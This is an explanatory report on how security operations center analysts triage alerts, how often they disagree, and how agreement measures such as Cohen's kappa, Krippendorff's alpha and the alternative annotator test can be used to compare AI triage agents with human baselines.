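# Human analyst baselines and disagreement between analysts in security operations

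## What security analysts decide and what a human baseline measures

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. Much of its work begins when detection tools send alerts about possible attacks. Analysts read the alerts, gather evidence and decide which ones matter. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the security training organization SANS, found that almost every SOC does this work. It also found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

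Some of the newer tools are AI agents, which gather evidence with other tools and reach a verdict by themselves. Companies and researchers say these agents match human analysts. Testing that claim requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same tasks. A baseline is hard to establish for security alerts because analysts often reach different verdicts on the same alert.

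### One alert from detection to investigation

In an invented example, an insurance company's infrastructure team runs a vulnerability scanner every week, a server that looks for outdated software before an attacker finds it. At two in the morning, the scanner tries to connect to 600 other machines within a few minutes, testing one port after another. Intruders often do this to find their next target, so the company's network detection tool raises an alert for internal scanning.

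A tier-one analyst, usually a junior member of the team, triages the alert by quickly making the first decision on whether to close it or pass it on. In *'Give Me Structure'*, Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with three senior experts to set down what a tier-one analyst should check in a network alert, in thirteen steps grouped into four stages. The analyst first considers whether the alert is relevant, for instance how specific the detection rule is and whether the affected network falls within the SOC's remit. The analyst then looks at earlier instances of the same alert and other alerts around the same machine. The third stage covers context, such as logs, traffic and the normal behavior of the host. In the last stage, the analyst looks for evidence of an attack, which includes ruling out known scanners as the source. Kersten and colleagues note that without such a guide,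 analysts rely mainly on tacit knowledge and their methods can differ greatly.

The analyst at the insurance company looks up the server in the asset database and finds it listed as a scanner. The account running the scan is the usual one, and the same alert has appeared every week for three months, so the analyst closes the alert.

If the database had contained no entry for the server, the analyst could not have ruled out an intruder and would probably have escalated the alert, meaning passed it to a higher tier. (In a SOC that serves outside customers, escalating can also mean notifying the customer.) A tier-two analyst would then open an investigation, which takes longer and aims to establish what happened, how far it reached and what to do. The analyst might call the infrastructure team, check who logged in to the server before the scan, and look for changes on the 600 machines.

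Records of this kind are sometimes missing. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied network alerts at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Known internal scanners accounted for 194,518 alerts, but another 384 internal addresses had set off scanning alerts. Some of these belonged to legitimate scanners that other units had set up without properly informing the SOC, or that SOC members had set up but not properly documented. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a SOC member was using to test the center's blocking system.

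### Verdict, severity and explanation

After reviewing an alert, an analyst may record a verdict, a severity and an explanation, and colleagues can disagree about any of them. The verdict is a decision such as true positive or false positive. The severity rates how serious the matter is, usually on an ordered scale. The explanation gives the cause of the alert and the evidence for that cause.

Two analysts at the insurance company might both call the scan harmless and still rate its severity differently. One might choose the lowest severity because nothing happened, while the other rates it higher because an intruder who took over the machine could reach 600 others. Their explanations can also differ in quality. "Weekly scan from the infrastructure team's scanner, usual account" gives a colleague something to check, but "internal address, looks normal" does not. An analyst relying on the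 second explanation would also close next month's alert, even if an intruder had taken over the scanner by then.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested whether analysts could explain their verdicts as well as reach the right ones. Twelve analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases drawn from real alerts in their own SOC and write down their reasons. All twelve gave the right verdict on a scheduled vulnerability scan, and eight explained it correctly. On a case about developers' network traffic, eleven gave the right verdict but only one could explain it. Of all 72 answers, 60 had the right verdict, but only 22 also had a correct explanation.

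The marking was strict. An answer such as "everything is normal" earned no credit, and Moosmann and colleagues concede that some analysts may have known the cause but expressed it badly. Grading explanations also takes judgment, and the three reviewers initially agreed on 82% of their codes. Even so, scoring only the verdicts would have given this group 83% and hidden most of the differences between its members.

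### The benign trigger

The scanner alert is also hard to classify because the detection rule worked as its author intended, but there was no attack. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) uses one interviewee's term for this, "benign trigger", meaning an alert that fired correctly on behavior that turned out to be harmless. The paper draws on interviews with 21 practitioners from seven SOCs, one of whom said that whether such an alert is a false positive depends on how you see the term.

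Two analysts can agree on every fact about the scan and still record different verdicts. One writes "false positive" because nobody attacked the company, while the other writes "true positive" because the rule was meant to detect scans and did. Software makers have dealt with this in different ways. Microsoft Sentinel requires users to choose a reason when closing an incident, and the options include "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected". An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site gives the example of a penetration test, an attack that an organization commissions against itself. Microsoft Defender uses the label "Informational, expected activity", and Splunk also offers a separate benign-positive label. By contrast, ACE's *Disposition*, a page of definitions for an alert-handling tool, puts harmless matches under "false positive" and expected ones under "ignore". Moosmann and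 colleagues counted their scheduled scan as a false positive but noted that researchers disagree about this.

The choice of label can affect a comparison more than any other factor. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the alerts they analyzed as benign triggers. Two analysts who understood all of these alerts identically but labeled benign triggers differently would give different verdicts on about half of them. A researcher can remove this disagreement by merging all harmless categories into one. This doesn't work if an analyst has labeled benign triggers as true positives, because the record then doesn't distinguish a routine scan from a break-in.

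Failed attacks raise a similar difficulty. Yang and colleagues put at least 27% of alerts in a separate class of attack attempts, in which a real attacker did no damage. Under the process that Kersten and colleagues describe, an analyst may decide not to escalate an unsuccessful attack. An analyst judging whether the activity was malicious will disagree on such alerts with one judging whether anyone needs to act.

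### Tiers are job roles

Claims about agents often name a tier as if it were a level of ability. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) summarizes the standard model, in which tier one triages, tier two investigates, tier three hunts for hidden threats and handles major incidents, and a fourth tier manages the SOC. Practice varies a good deal. MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, says in its handbook *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) that there are thousands of SOCs, no two organized in exactly the same way. In some small organizations, security is an extra duty for staff with other jobs. According to Crowley, some SOCs hand first-line triage to an outside firm, which escalates to internal staff.

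The people in the role also vary. At the SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied, tier-one analysts were interns from a university security program who stayed for four to six months. Moosmann and colleagues tested full-time employees, from junior to senior. A baseline of "tier-one analysts" could describe either kind of group.

Analysts in the same role can also differ in skill. Kersten and colleagues tested five newly hired analysts who had received only the SOC's ordinary training. One recognized eight of nine alerts that deserved escalation, while another recognized three of eight. The analysts judged partly different sets of alerts, and the numbers are small, but this is a wide spread for people with the same job, background and training. Experience is also an unreliable guide to skill. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, a participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of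 the weakest reasoning.

### Three meanings of "human level"

In one sense, an agent is at human level if it is as accurate as analysts. To show this, a tester must score the agent and the analysts on the same alerts, comparing their verdicts with a reference verdict, the one treated as correct for that alert. The result can be no more reliable than the reference verdicts, which are often one senior person's opinion.

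A tester can also evaluate the agent without a correct answer, by checking whether it agrees with analysts as much as they agree with each other. The usual measures are the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, and kappa, which adjusts that share for the agreement expected by chance.

The third meaning is usefulness in the job, which depends on whether the SOC stops more attacks or saves time, and whether tier-two analysts can act on what the agent hands over.

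An agent can agree with analysts as often as they agree with each other and still be less accurate than they are. Suppose two analysts each judge 100 alerts as malicious or harmless. Each gets 90 right, and their mistakes fall on different alerts, so they agree on 80. An agent that repeated all twenty of their mistakes and added ten of its own would also agree with each analyst on 80 alerts, but it would get only 70 right. An agent can also be as accurate as the analysts while agreeing with them less often than they agree with each other. If both analysts make the same ten mistakes, they agree on all 100 alerts. An agent that makes ten different mistakes also gets 90 right, but it agrees with each analyst on only 80.

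An agent's usefulness depends on things that neither score measures. An agent may correctly close the scanner alert every week with the note "internal traffic, no threat", but any colleague who reviews the case must then look up the server again. Conversely, an agent that makes more mistakes than a tier-one analyst could still be useful on the night shift of a SOC where alerts otherwise wait until morning.

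### Precision, recall and base rate

Accuracy needs more than one number, because a missed attack and a needless escalation have very different consequences. As an example, the table compares a tier-two analyst's reference verdicts with 100 of the verdicts given by the five analysts with ordinary training in the experiment by Kersten and colleagues. It treats "worth escalating" as equivalent to "malicious".

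| | Reference: worth escalating | Reference: not worth escalating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst: worth escalating | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| Analyst: not worth escalating | 15 | 53 | 68 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

Precision, the share of items called malicious that are malicious, was 91% (29 of 32). Recall, the share of malicious items that were called malicious, was 66% (29 of 44). The analysts rarely raised false alarms but missed about a third of the malicious items, a difference that their overall accuracy of 82% doesn't show.

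The base rate is the share of items in a set that are truly malicious, here 44%. The researchers had to inject simulated attacks to get enough positive cases, because real attacks are rare. Yang and colleagues could tie only 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts to successful attacks, about 0.01%. That figure covers a monitoring tool's raw output, including alerts the center's systems handled automatically, so the base rate in an analyst's own queue may well be higher, though probably still far below 44%.

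A lower base rate changes the scores even when skill stays the same. Suppose the same analysts face 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are malicious, and make errors at the same rates as before. They catch 66 attacks and escalate about 530 harmless alerts. Recall remains 66%, but precision drops from 91% to 11%. The share of correct verdicts rises to 94%, although closing every alert unread would score 99%. An agent's accuracy on one set of alerts can therefore be compared with an analyst's accuracy on another only if the two sets have similar base rates and difficulty.

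### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of research on analysts' verdicts suit different questions. Having several people review the same alerts measures how often they agree, but not who is right. Scoring junior analysts against a senior analyst gives precision and recall, provided that the senior analyst's verdicts are sound. Trials of AI assistance often include a control group of analysts working without AI, which can serve as a human baseline under test conditions. Interviews and observation can uncover why analysts disagree, but not how often each reason applies. Severity studies test a finer judgment than malicious or harmless, and some use software flaws instead of alerts. Most direct comparisons between AI agents and analysts come from product announcements and benchmarks, and their value depends on who the analysts were, how much time they had and what counted as a match.

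## How agreement is calculated and what it can prove

Two judges in a SOC, whether analysts or agents, usually have a high agreement rate because each closes nearly every alert. Kappa corrects for the agreement that these high closure rates would produce by chance, although statisticians still argue about the correction.

### Kappa and the base rate

Suppose two analysts judge the same 1,000 alerts, and each calls 30 of them malicious.

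| | Second analyst: malicious | Second analyst: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: malicious | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First analyst: harmless | 10 | 960 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 alerts, or 98%. Chance agreement is what they would reach if each handed out the same number of malicious verdicts at random. Both would then call an alert malicious 0.09% of the time (3% of 3%) and harmless 94.09% of the time (97% of 97%), which adds up to 94.2%. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the following formula in 1960:

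kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.98 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.66. The bottom of the fraction is the largest possible improvement on chance, so these analysts achieved about two thirds of it. A negative kappa means that two analysts agree less often than they would by chance.

An agent that closes every alert unread would agree with either analyst on 97% of alerts, only one percentage point below the analysts' agreement with each other. The agreement expected by chance is also 97%, so the agent's kappa is 0. An agreement rate in a vendor's announcement therefore means little without the base rate.

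Researchers can also calculate agreement separately for each verdict, as *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends for medical diagnosis. When one of these analysts calls an alert malicious, the other agrees 67% of the time, compared with 99% for harmless verdicts. The agent that closes every alert scores 0% for malicious verdicts and 98% for harmless ones.

Kappa is also imprecise because malicious alerts are rare. On these 1,000 alerts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.8. With the same proportions on 100 alerts, it would run from about 0.2 to the maximum of 1.

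### More judges, ordered scales and missing verdicts

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges who rated the same items. For larger groups, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which compares every pair of judges on each item. If three of ten analysts call an alert malicious and seven call it harmless, 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 53%. The formula averages this share over all alerts, then corrects for chance agreement, estimated from how often the whole group used each verdict.

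Weighted kappa suits ordered scales such as severity. Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between "low" and "medium" the same as one between "low" and "critical", while weighted kappa gives partial credit when the ratings are close. The researcher chooses the weights, and different weights can give different results on the same ratings.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, with ordered or unordered categories, and with missing answers. Handling missing answers matters in a SOC, where analysts on different shifts may each have judged only some of the alerts.

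### Objections to kappa

The main complaint about kappa is that it depends on the base rate. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners judged whether the left eyes of 60 dogs were healthy enough for breeding. Both approved 52 eyes, both rejected one, and they disagreed on seven. Their agreement rate was 88%, but kappa was 0.18. The researchers then rearranged the data so that both examiners approved 27 eyes, both rejected 26, and they still disagreed on seven. Agreement stayed at 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

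Some statisticians regard this as a paradox and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that AC1 stays close to the observed agreement when one category dominates, while kappa falls. Kowalska and colleagues also describe an adjusted kappa, equal to twice the observed agreement minus 1, which is 0.77 for the original left-eye data.

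Kappa's defenders can reply that the low figure reflects a real problem. Of the eight left eyes that at least one examiner rejected, both rejected only one. In the rearranged data, both rejected 26 of 33, so the examiners really were better at identifying bad eyes in the second set. The alternatives can hide such differences. AC1 is 0.98 for the two analysts with 1,000 alerts and 0.97 for the agent that closes everything without reading it. The adjusted kappa is 0.96 and 0.94, so a SOC could hardly tell the two cases apart using either measure.

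Kappa depends on how common malicious alerts are, which makes it hard to compare across studies. Two analysts who are each right on 85% of malicious alerts and 85% of harmless ones, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would have a kappa of 0.49 if half the alerts were malicious. If only 3% were, their kappa would fall to 0.10 with no change in skill, because most of their malicious verdicts would be false alarms, which would seldom fall on the same alerts. A kappa from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to agreement on a live queue, and an agent's kappa can be compared with the analysts' only if both are measured on the same alerts. Differences in how readily judges escalate alerts also limit how high kappa can go.

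A second complaint is about the labels given to kappa values. The best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, calls 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide. Other scales use different boundaries, and the examiners' 0.18 counts as "slight" on one scale and "poor" on two others. The labels do not apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. They can mislead even for kappa, since the analysts' 0.66 counts as "substantial" although each analyst closed a third of the alerts that the other called malicious.

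### When the reference verdict may be wrong

All of these measures count a shared mistake as agreement. To see how much this matters, suppose again that each analyst is right on 85% of alerts, there are only two possible verdicts, and mistakes are independent, meaning that one analyst's mistake on an alert does not make a colleague's more likely.

If two analysts are each right on 85% of alerts and their errors are independent, they are both right on 72.25% and both wrong on 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%. A perfect agent would agree with either analyst on 85%, so a tester who used one analyst's verdicts as the reference would record a 15% error rate for it. An agent that copied that analyst's verdicts would score 100%. Any score above 85% would mean that the agent shared some of the analyst's mistakes.

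An imperfect reference also makes good agents look more alike than they are. Against this analyst, an agent that is right 85% of the time scores 74.5%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 81.5%, and a perfect one scores 85%. A 15-point range in accuracy therefore appears as a range of about 10 points in agreement.

A panel of three such analysts makes a better reference. All three are right on 61.4% of alerts, and exactly two are right on another 32.5%. Their majority verdict is therefore right about 94% of the time, and a perfect agent would agree with it about 94% of the time.

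These results hold only if analysts make mistakes independently, which is unlikely within one SOC because colleagues have the same training, tools and records. The undocumented scanner at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, for example, could have misled anyone who checked the same list of known scanners. Suppose that 10% of alerts mislead every analyst in this way, and that each analyst makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to have an overall accuracy of 85%.

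| | All mistakes independent | 10% of alerts mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Two analysts agree with each other | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| A perfect agent agrees with one analyst | 85% | 85% |
| An agent that copies one analyst agrees with another | 74.5% | 90.6% |
| A majority of three analysts is right | 93.9% | 89.2% |

When the analysts share mistakes, they agree with each other more often than a perfect agent agrees with any of them. The copying agent now also agrees often with an analyst it never copied, so comparing it with a second analyst would not reveal the copying. The majority verdict loses more than half of its advantage over a single analyst. The worst result for a buyer is that an agent that misjudged the same 10% of alerts but was otherwise perfect would agree with each analyst 95% of the time, compared with 85% for an agent that was never wrong.

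High agreement between analysts therefore does not show that they are accurate. An agreement rate of about 90.5% could come from two analysts who are each 95% accurate and make independent mistakes, or from the two in the right-hand column of the table, who are each 85% accurate. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* concludes that kappa can indicate validity only under certain circumstances, and warns about mistakes that are not independent. Kowalska and colleagues suggest latent class models for measuring accuracy. These models estimate each judge's error rate from how several judges agree, without a reference verdict. But the simple versions assume independent mistakes, so they would estimate the accuracy of the analysts in the right-hand column at 95% instead of 85%.

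The human baseline also depends on how a researcher combines people's answers. If three analysts are each correct 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is correct 94% of the time. Each of them agrees with that verdict 87% of the time, but a fourth analyst of equal skill agrees with it only 81% of the time, because each panel member's own vote helps decide the majority.

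Researchers have calculated human scores on language benchmarks in different ways. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best systems had passed the human score on six of them. For most of the tests, researchers had taken a majority vote of several people, but for one they had averaged individual scores. For another benchmark, SQuAD 1.1, researchers had compared one person's answer with other people's answers, which probably understated human performance. Declerck and colleagues also found errors and ambiguous items among the reference answers.

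### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a way to compare a model with a panel without letting anyone's own vote count in their favor. They designed it for language models that label text or images in place of human annotators, but it needs only verdicts, so it could also compare an agent with security analysts.

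1. At least three analysts and the agent judge the same alerts. Between 50 and 100 items are often enough.
2. The tester leaves out one analyst. For each alert, the tester works out what share of the remaining analysts gave the same verdict as the agent, and what share gave the same verdict as the analyst left out.
3. The tester counts how often the agent matched the remaining panel at least as well as the omitted analyst did, and how often the reverse was true. Ties count for both.
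4. A statistical test checks whether the agent's result is better than the analyst's result minus a margin. The margin allows for the agent being cheaper, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The tester repeats this for each analyst and corrects for running several tests. The agent passes if it wins against at least half of the analysts.

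Suppose that, on 100 alerts, the agent fits the remaining panel better than the omitted analyst does on 8, worse on 12 and equally well on 80. The agent does at least as well as the analyst on 88% of alerts, and the analyst does at least as well as the agent on 92%, a gap of 4 points. With a margin of 0.2, the agent wins this comparison. With a margin of 0.1, it does not, because 100 alerts are too few to rule out a true gap of 10 points. Whether the agent wins can therefore depend on the margin the tester chooses. Calderon and colleagues say that testers should justify their choice and report how well the human panel agreed, since an agent can also pass because the analysts were weak.

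Passing shows that the agent can stand in for a typical panel member, within the margin, but not that the agent is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categories such as verdicts, a judge that always repeats the panel's majority verdict gets the highest possible score. When the whole panel is wrong about an alert, a correct agent scores below every analyst on that alert. In the earlier example, where 10% of alerts mislead everyone, a perfect agent would score about 6 points below each analyst, while an agent that was misled by the same alerts but made no other mistakes would score about 4 points above.

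Rare malicious alerts cause a separate problem. If each analyst calls 3% of alerts malicious, an agent that closes every alert can trail any of them by at most 3 points. That is well within every suggested margin, so the agent passes. Calderon and colleagues found a similar case in ratings of text summaries, where 89% of items had the top score and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. They address this by weighting the items so that each category counts equally. But weighting reduces statistical power. With three malicious alerts in a set of 100, the weighted test has only about as much power as an unweighted test with 12 alerts.

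When there is only one trusted expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant that tests whether the agent matches the expert more often than less experienced people do. This would suit security studies that rely on one senior analyst.

A newer test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), drops the requirement that the same people judge every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and the mixed panel. The model passes if the mixed panel's disagreement is at most 10% higher than the human panel's, after allowing for sampling error. The test suits shift work better, but each alert still needs verdicts from at least three people, and most SOCs record only one.

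Omar and colleagues also checked whether passing the test is associated with accuracy. In simulations with known answers and 200 items, 98% of models that were more accurate than the people passed, as did less than 5% of those that were less accurate. On a set of photographs with known answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that agreement can substitute for accuracy when people are mostly right, as they were on 94% of the photographs. The researchers acknowledge that the test cannot detect mistakes that the model shares with the people. They also advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

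### Disagreement without error

Some alerts do not contain enough evidence to settle a verdict. Suppose that an unlisted server scans its neighbors at night, the login records have expired, and nobody on the infrastructure team answers the phone. One analyst escalates the alert because an intruder is possible, and another closes it because similar scans have always been harmless. One verdict must be wrong, but both analysts may have reasoned well from the evidence they had.

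*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why people give different ratings. They may interpret the item differently, make a careless mistake, or consider more than one answer reasonable but be forced to choose. The third reason can distort a comparison between an agent and analysts even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that 20% of alerts are impossible to settle, and everyone recognizes which ones they are. Choosing independently, each analyst escalates four fifths of these to be safe, while the agent closes four fifths. On all other alerts, everyone agrees. Two analysts then agree on about 94% of alerts, and the agent agrees with each analyst on about 86%. The agent looks worse, although it interpreted every alert as the analysts did and differs only in how it handles the ones that can't be settled.

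Adding an "undetermined" verdict would bring all of them to full agreement. Guerdan and colleagues recommend such an option. In their simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option was as useful for choosing between models as three ratings without it. They also compared five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. Under one assumption about how people had handled unclear comments, the model that scored best on the usual agreement measure was 34% worse than the best of the five at reproducing human decisions on which comments to allow.

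Escalation only partly serves as an "undetermined" verdict in a SOC. A tier-one analyst may escalate an alert because it is clearly an attack or because evidence is missing, and the recorded verdict is often the same, so a researcher who wants to separate the two has to ask for the reason. Having the same analyst judge an alert again some weeks later can help identify careless mistakes, since a careful analyst with the same evidence should usually reach the same verdict.

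Alerts also differ from toxicity ratings because the facts may emerge later. If the infrastructure team confirms the next morning that the server was its own, the reference verdict becomes "harmless". The analyst who escalated the alert then counts as wrong, even if escalating was the best decision at the time.

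## Studies in which several analysts judge the same alerts

SOCs rarely collect two verdicts on the same alert, because a second investigation takes time that analysts need for other alerts. At the SOC studied in *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (Kersten, Darré and colleagues, 2025), analysts can mark an alert as claimed so that colleagues leave it alone. Researchers who want to measure agreement therefore have to arrange for several analysts to judge the same alerts, which requires analysts' working hours and data that companies seldom share.

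Few studies have had several analysts judge the same alerts. Moosmann and colleagues searched the literature for studies in which SOC staff explain their decisions and kept 55 papers that involved users. Of these, 34 relied on interviews and only seven on a hands-on exercise. Their search could have missed studies that measured only agreement, but such studies are clearly scarce. Three studies in working SOCs report enough to show how closely analysts agreed, and together they tested 20 people.

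In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues had five tier-one analysts investigate 200 alerts, with two analysts on each alert. The main text reports the agreement between the two researchers who coded the recordings (88%), but not how often the analysts agreed on a verdict.

### How often analysts give the same verdict

In the 30-minute test by Moosmann and colleagues, twelve analysts at one European SOC used their normal tools to judge six cases from some weeks earlier. Moosmann and colleagues don't report how often the analysts agreed, so the last column below is calculated from their table of individual answers. It shows the share of all pairs of analysts who gave the same verdict, leaving out blank answers.

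| Case | Reference verdict | Right | Wrong | Blank | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scheduled vulnerability scan | False positive | 12 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2. Developers' network traffic | False positive | 11 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 3. Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True positive | 9 | 3 | 0 | 59% |
| 4. Windows connectivity check | False positive | 9 | 3 | 0 | 59% |
| 5. Repeated Wi-Fi traffic flagged as malicious | False positive | 9 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
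| 6. Quarantined malicious script | True positive | 10 | 1 | 1 | 82% |

Average agreement is about 78%, and Fleiss' kappa, the version of kappa for groups, is about 0.51. Both figures depend heavily on the choice of cases. The researchers picked the six cases by hand to vary in difficulty, and without the two unanimous ones, agreement would be 67% and kappa 0.34. Counting a blank answer as a separate verdict would lower agreement on all six to 71%.

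The reference verdict for case 4 is uncertain. The paper's table of cases lists it as a trivial false positive, but a footnote describes it as a true alarm because the machine should never have sent the traffic. Both could be fair if the alert pointed to a real fault but not to an attack. If the footnote is correct and the nine analysts marked right answered "false positive", the group's accuracy would fall from 83% to 75%, while agreement would stay at 78%.

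Participants in the exercise couldn't talk to each other, although 92% said they consult colleagues when unsure. They also had to label each alert a true or false positive, so they couldn't pass a doubtful case to someone else. Final decisions made by whole shifts might agree more often.

Kersten and colleagues found a similar level of agreement when analysts spent much more time on each alert. They tested four tier-one analysts who had joined the same SOC about two months earlier. Two judged one set of ten alerts, and the other two judged a different set of ten. Simulated attacks caused half of the alerts in each set. All four analysts used a new tool that guided them through the steps of an investigation and explained their thinking aloud as they worked. The median investigation took ten minutes.

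Judged against a tier-two analyst's verdicts, the analysts were right 36 times out of 40. Their four mistakes fell on four different alerts, so the pairs agreed on 16 of 20 alerts, or 80%. Kappa, again calculated from the published answers, is about 0.6 for each pair. With only 20 alerts, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from roughly 58% to 92%. Half of these alerts were worth escalating, so kappa would probably be lower on a live queue.

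Because the researchers recorded the sessions, they could trace each mistake:

- One analyst dismissed an alert because the attacker's server was no longer active. It may have been active when the alert first fired.
- Another saw no suspicious activity in the 30 minutes after an alert and dismissed it. The tool's standard search stopped at 30 minutes, and the relevant activity came later.
- A third saw an infected machine contact an attacker's server but thought that the server was only checking for a response.
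- The fourth correctly judged an event to be malicious but unsuccessful, then escalated it. The SOC's rules reserve escalation for attacks that succeed at least in part.

Only the third mistake came from misjudging the evidence. The first came from replaying an old alert, the second from a search setting, and the fourth from a different view of what the verdict meant. Studies in which several analysts judge the same alerts can therefore understate how much analysts agree about the facts, especially if researchers record only the final verdict.

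### The same verdict for different reasons

Analysts who agree on a verdict can also disagree about its cause. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, four of the twelve analysts gave the right verdict on all six cases, so their verdicts agreed completely. None of the four explained more than two cases correctly, and they succeeded on different ones. For example, one explained the vulnerability scan and the connectivity check, while another explained the developers' traffic and the blocked contact with an attacker's server. At most two of the four explained any given case correctly.

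The paper gives three percentages for correct explanations across the whole group. All use the same 22 answers, but each divides them by a different total:

| Share | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 22 of 72 | All answers that the twelve analysts could have given |
| 37% | 22 of 60 | Answers with the right verdict |
| 39% | 22 of 57 | Answers with the right verdict and a written explanation |

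The 31% figure is the best one for a comparison with an agent, because it counts every case that an analyst failed to judge or explain. An agent that always writes something would have an unfair advantage if testers left out the analysts' blanks. (The ticks in the paper's table of individual answers add up to 23 correct explanations, not 22, which would raise each percentage by about one point.)

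These numbers also depend on how reviewers read short notes written under time pressure. Only one analyst received credit for explaining the developers' traffic, for the note "developer test", and that credit depended on one reviewer's knowledge of the SOC. Another of the three reviewers had rejected the note as vague, but the one who knew the SOC accepted it because a firewall rule specifically allowed such tests.

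Experts can disagree about evidence even when they have no time limit and don't have to write explanations. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), one expert from a SOC marked which events mattered in a set of sequences, and a second independently did the same for a random 11% of them. Their marks were identical for about 40% of the sequences they both reviewed. For about 20%, similarity was below 0.4 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern of marks). The paper concludes that one expert's marks provide a good baseline, which is reasonable for most of the sequences. But in about one in five, the experts largely pointed to different evidence, so a tester who scored an agent against only one of them would sometimes penalize it for choosing the other's evidence.

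### Different thresholds for escalation

The largest study by number of verdicts reports much lower agreement. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, wanted to know whether models could select alerts that deserve an analyst's attention. They recruited four analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications operator and prepared four sets from 74,909 alerts that the SOC had already judged:

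- The anomaly set contained alerts that one model ranked as the most unusual.
- The learned set contained alerts that a second model ranked highest, after training with rewards for good escalation decisions.
- The overlap set contained alerts that both models selected.
- The comparison set was a random sample of alerts that neither model had placed in its top groups.

The analysts did not see the models' scores or the SOC's earlier verdicts, and they did not know how the researchers had chosen the alerts. Each analyst judged two sets of alerts in separate sessions of about 45 minutes and marked every alert "escalate", "dismiss" or "needs more info". Together they made 13,798 decisions. The table gives their precision and recall against the SOC's earlier verdicts.

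| Set | Analyst | Alerts | Escalated | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 2 | 826 | 6.1% | 100% | 16.1% |
| Anomaly | 3 | 769 | 14.3% | 100% | 35.4% |
| Learned | 1 | 3,027 | 74.1% | 58.5% | 100% |
| Learned | 3 | 3,027 | 43.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlap | 4 | 149 | 14.8% | 72.7% | 27.1% |
| Comparison | 1 | 2,000 | 62.2% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| Comparison | 2 | 2,000 | 17.2% | 13.9% | 4.8% |
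| Comparison | 4 | 2,000 | 24.2% | 51.3% | 25.1% |

Kappa was 0.588 on the anomaly set and 0.422 on the learned set. On the comparison set, it averaged −0.021 across the three pairs of analysts, slightly worse than chance. Ghifiardi and Rachman conclude that analysts find it hard to judge queues consistently unless a model ranks them first, and that good ranking improves agreement.

Part of the disagreement arises simply because analysts escalate at very different rates, which prevents a high kappa. Suppose that Analysts 1 and 2 would rank the 2,000 comparison alerts identically, from most to least suspicious. Analyst 1 escalates the top 62.2% and Analyst 2 only the top 17.2%, so they disagree about the 45% in between and agree on the other 55%. At these rates, they would agree on 42% by chance. Their kappa is then (0.55 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.22, which is the highest possible at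 these rates.

The same calculation for the other pairs gives the upper limits below. For the anomaly set, it uses the 769 alerts that both analysts judged.

| Set | Escalation rates | Highest possible kappa | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 6.1% and 14.3% | 0.59 | 0.588 |
| Learned | 74.1% and 43.3% | 0.42 | 0.422 |
| Comparison (average of three pairs) | 62.2%, 17.2% and 24.2% | 0.45 | −0.021 |

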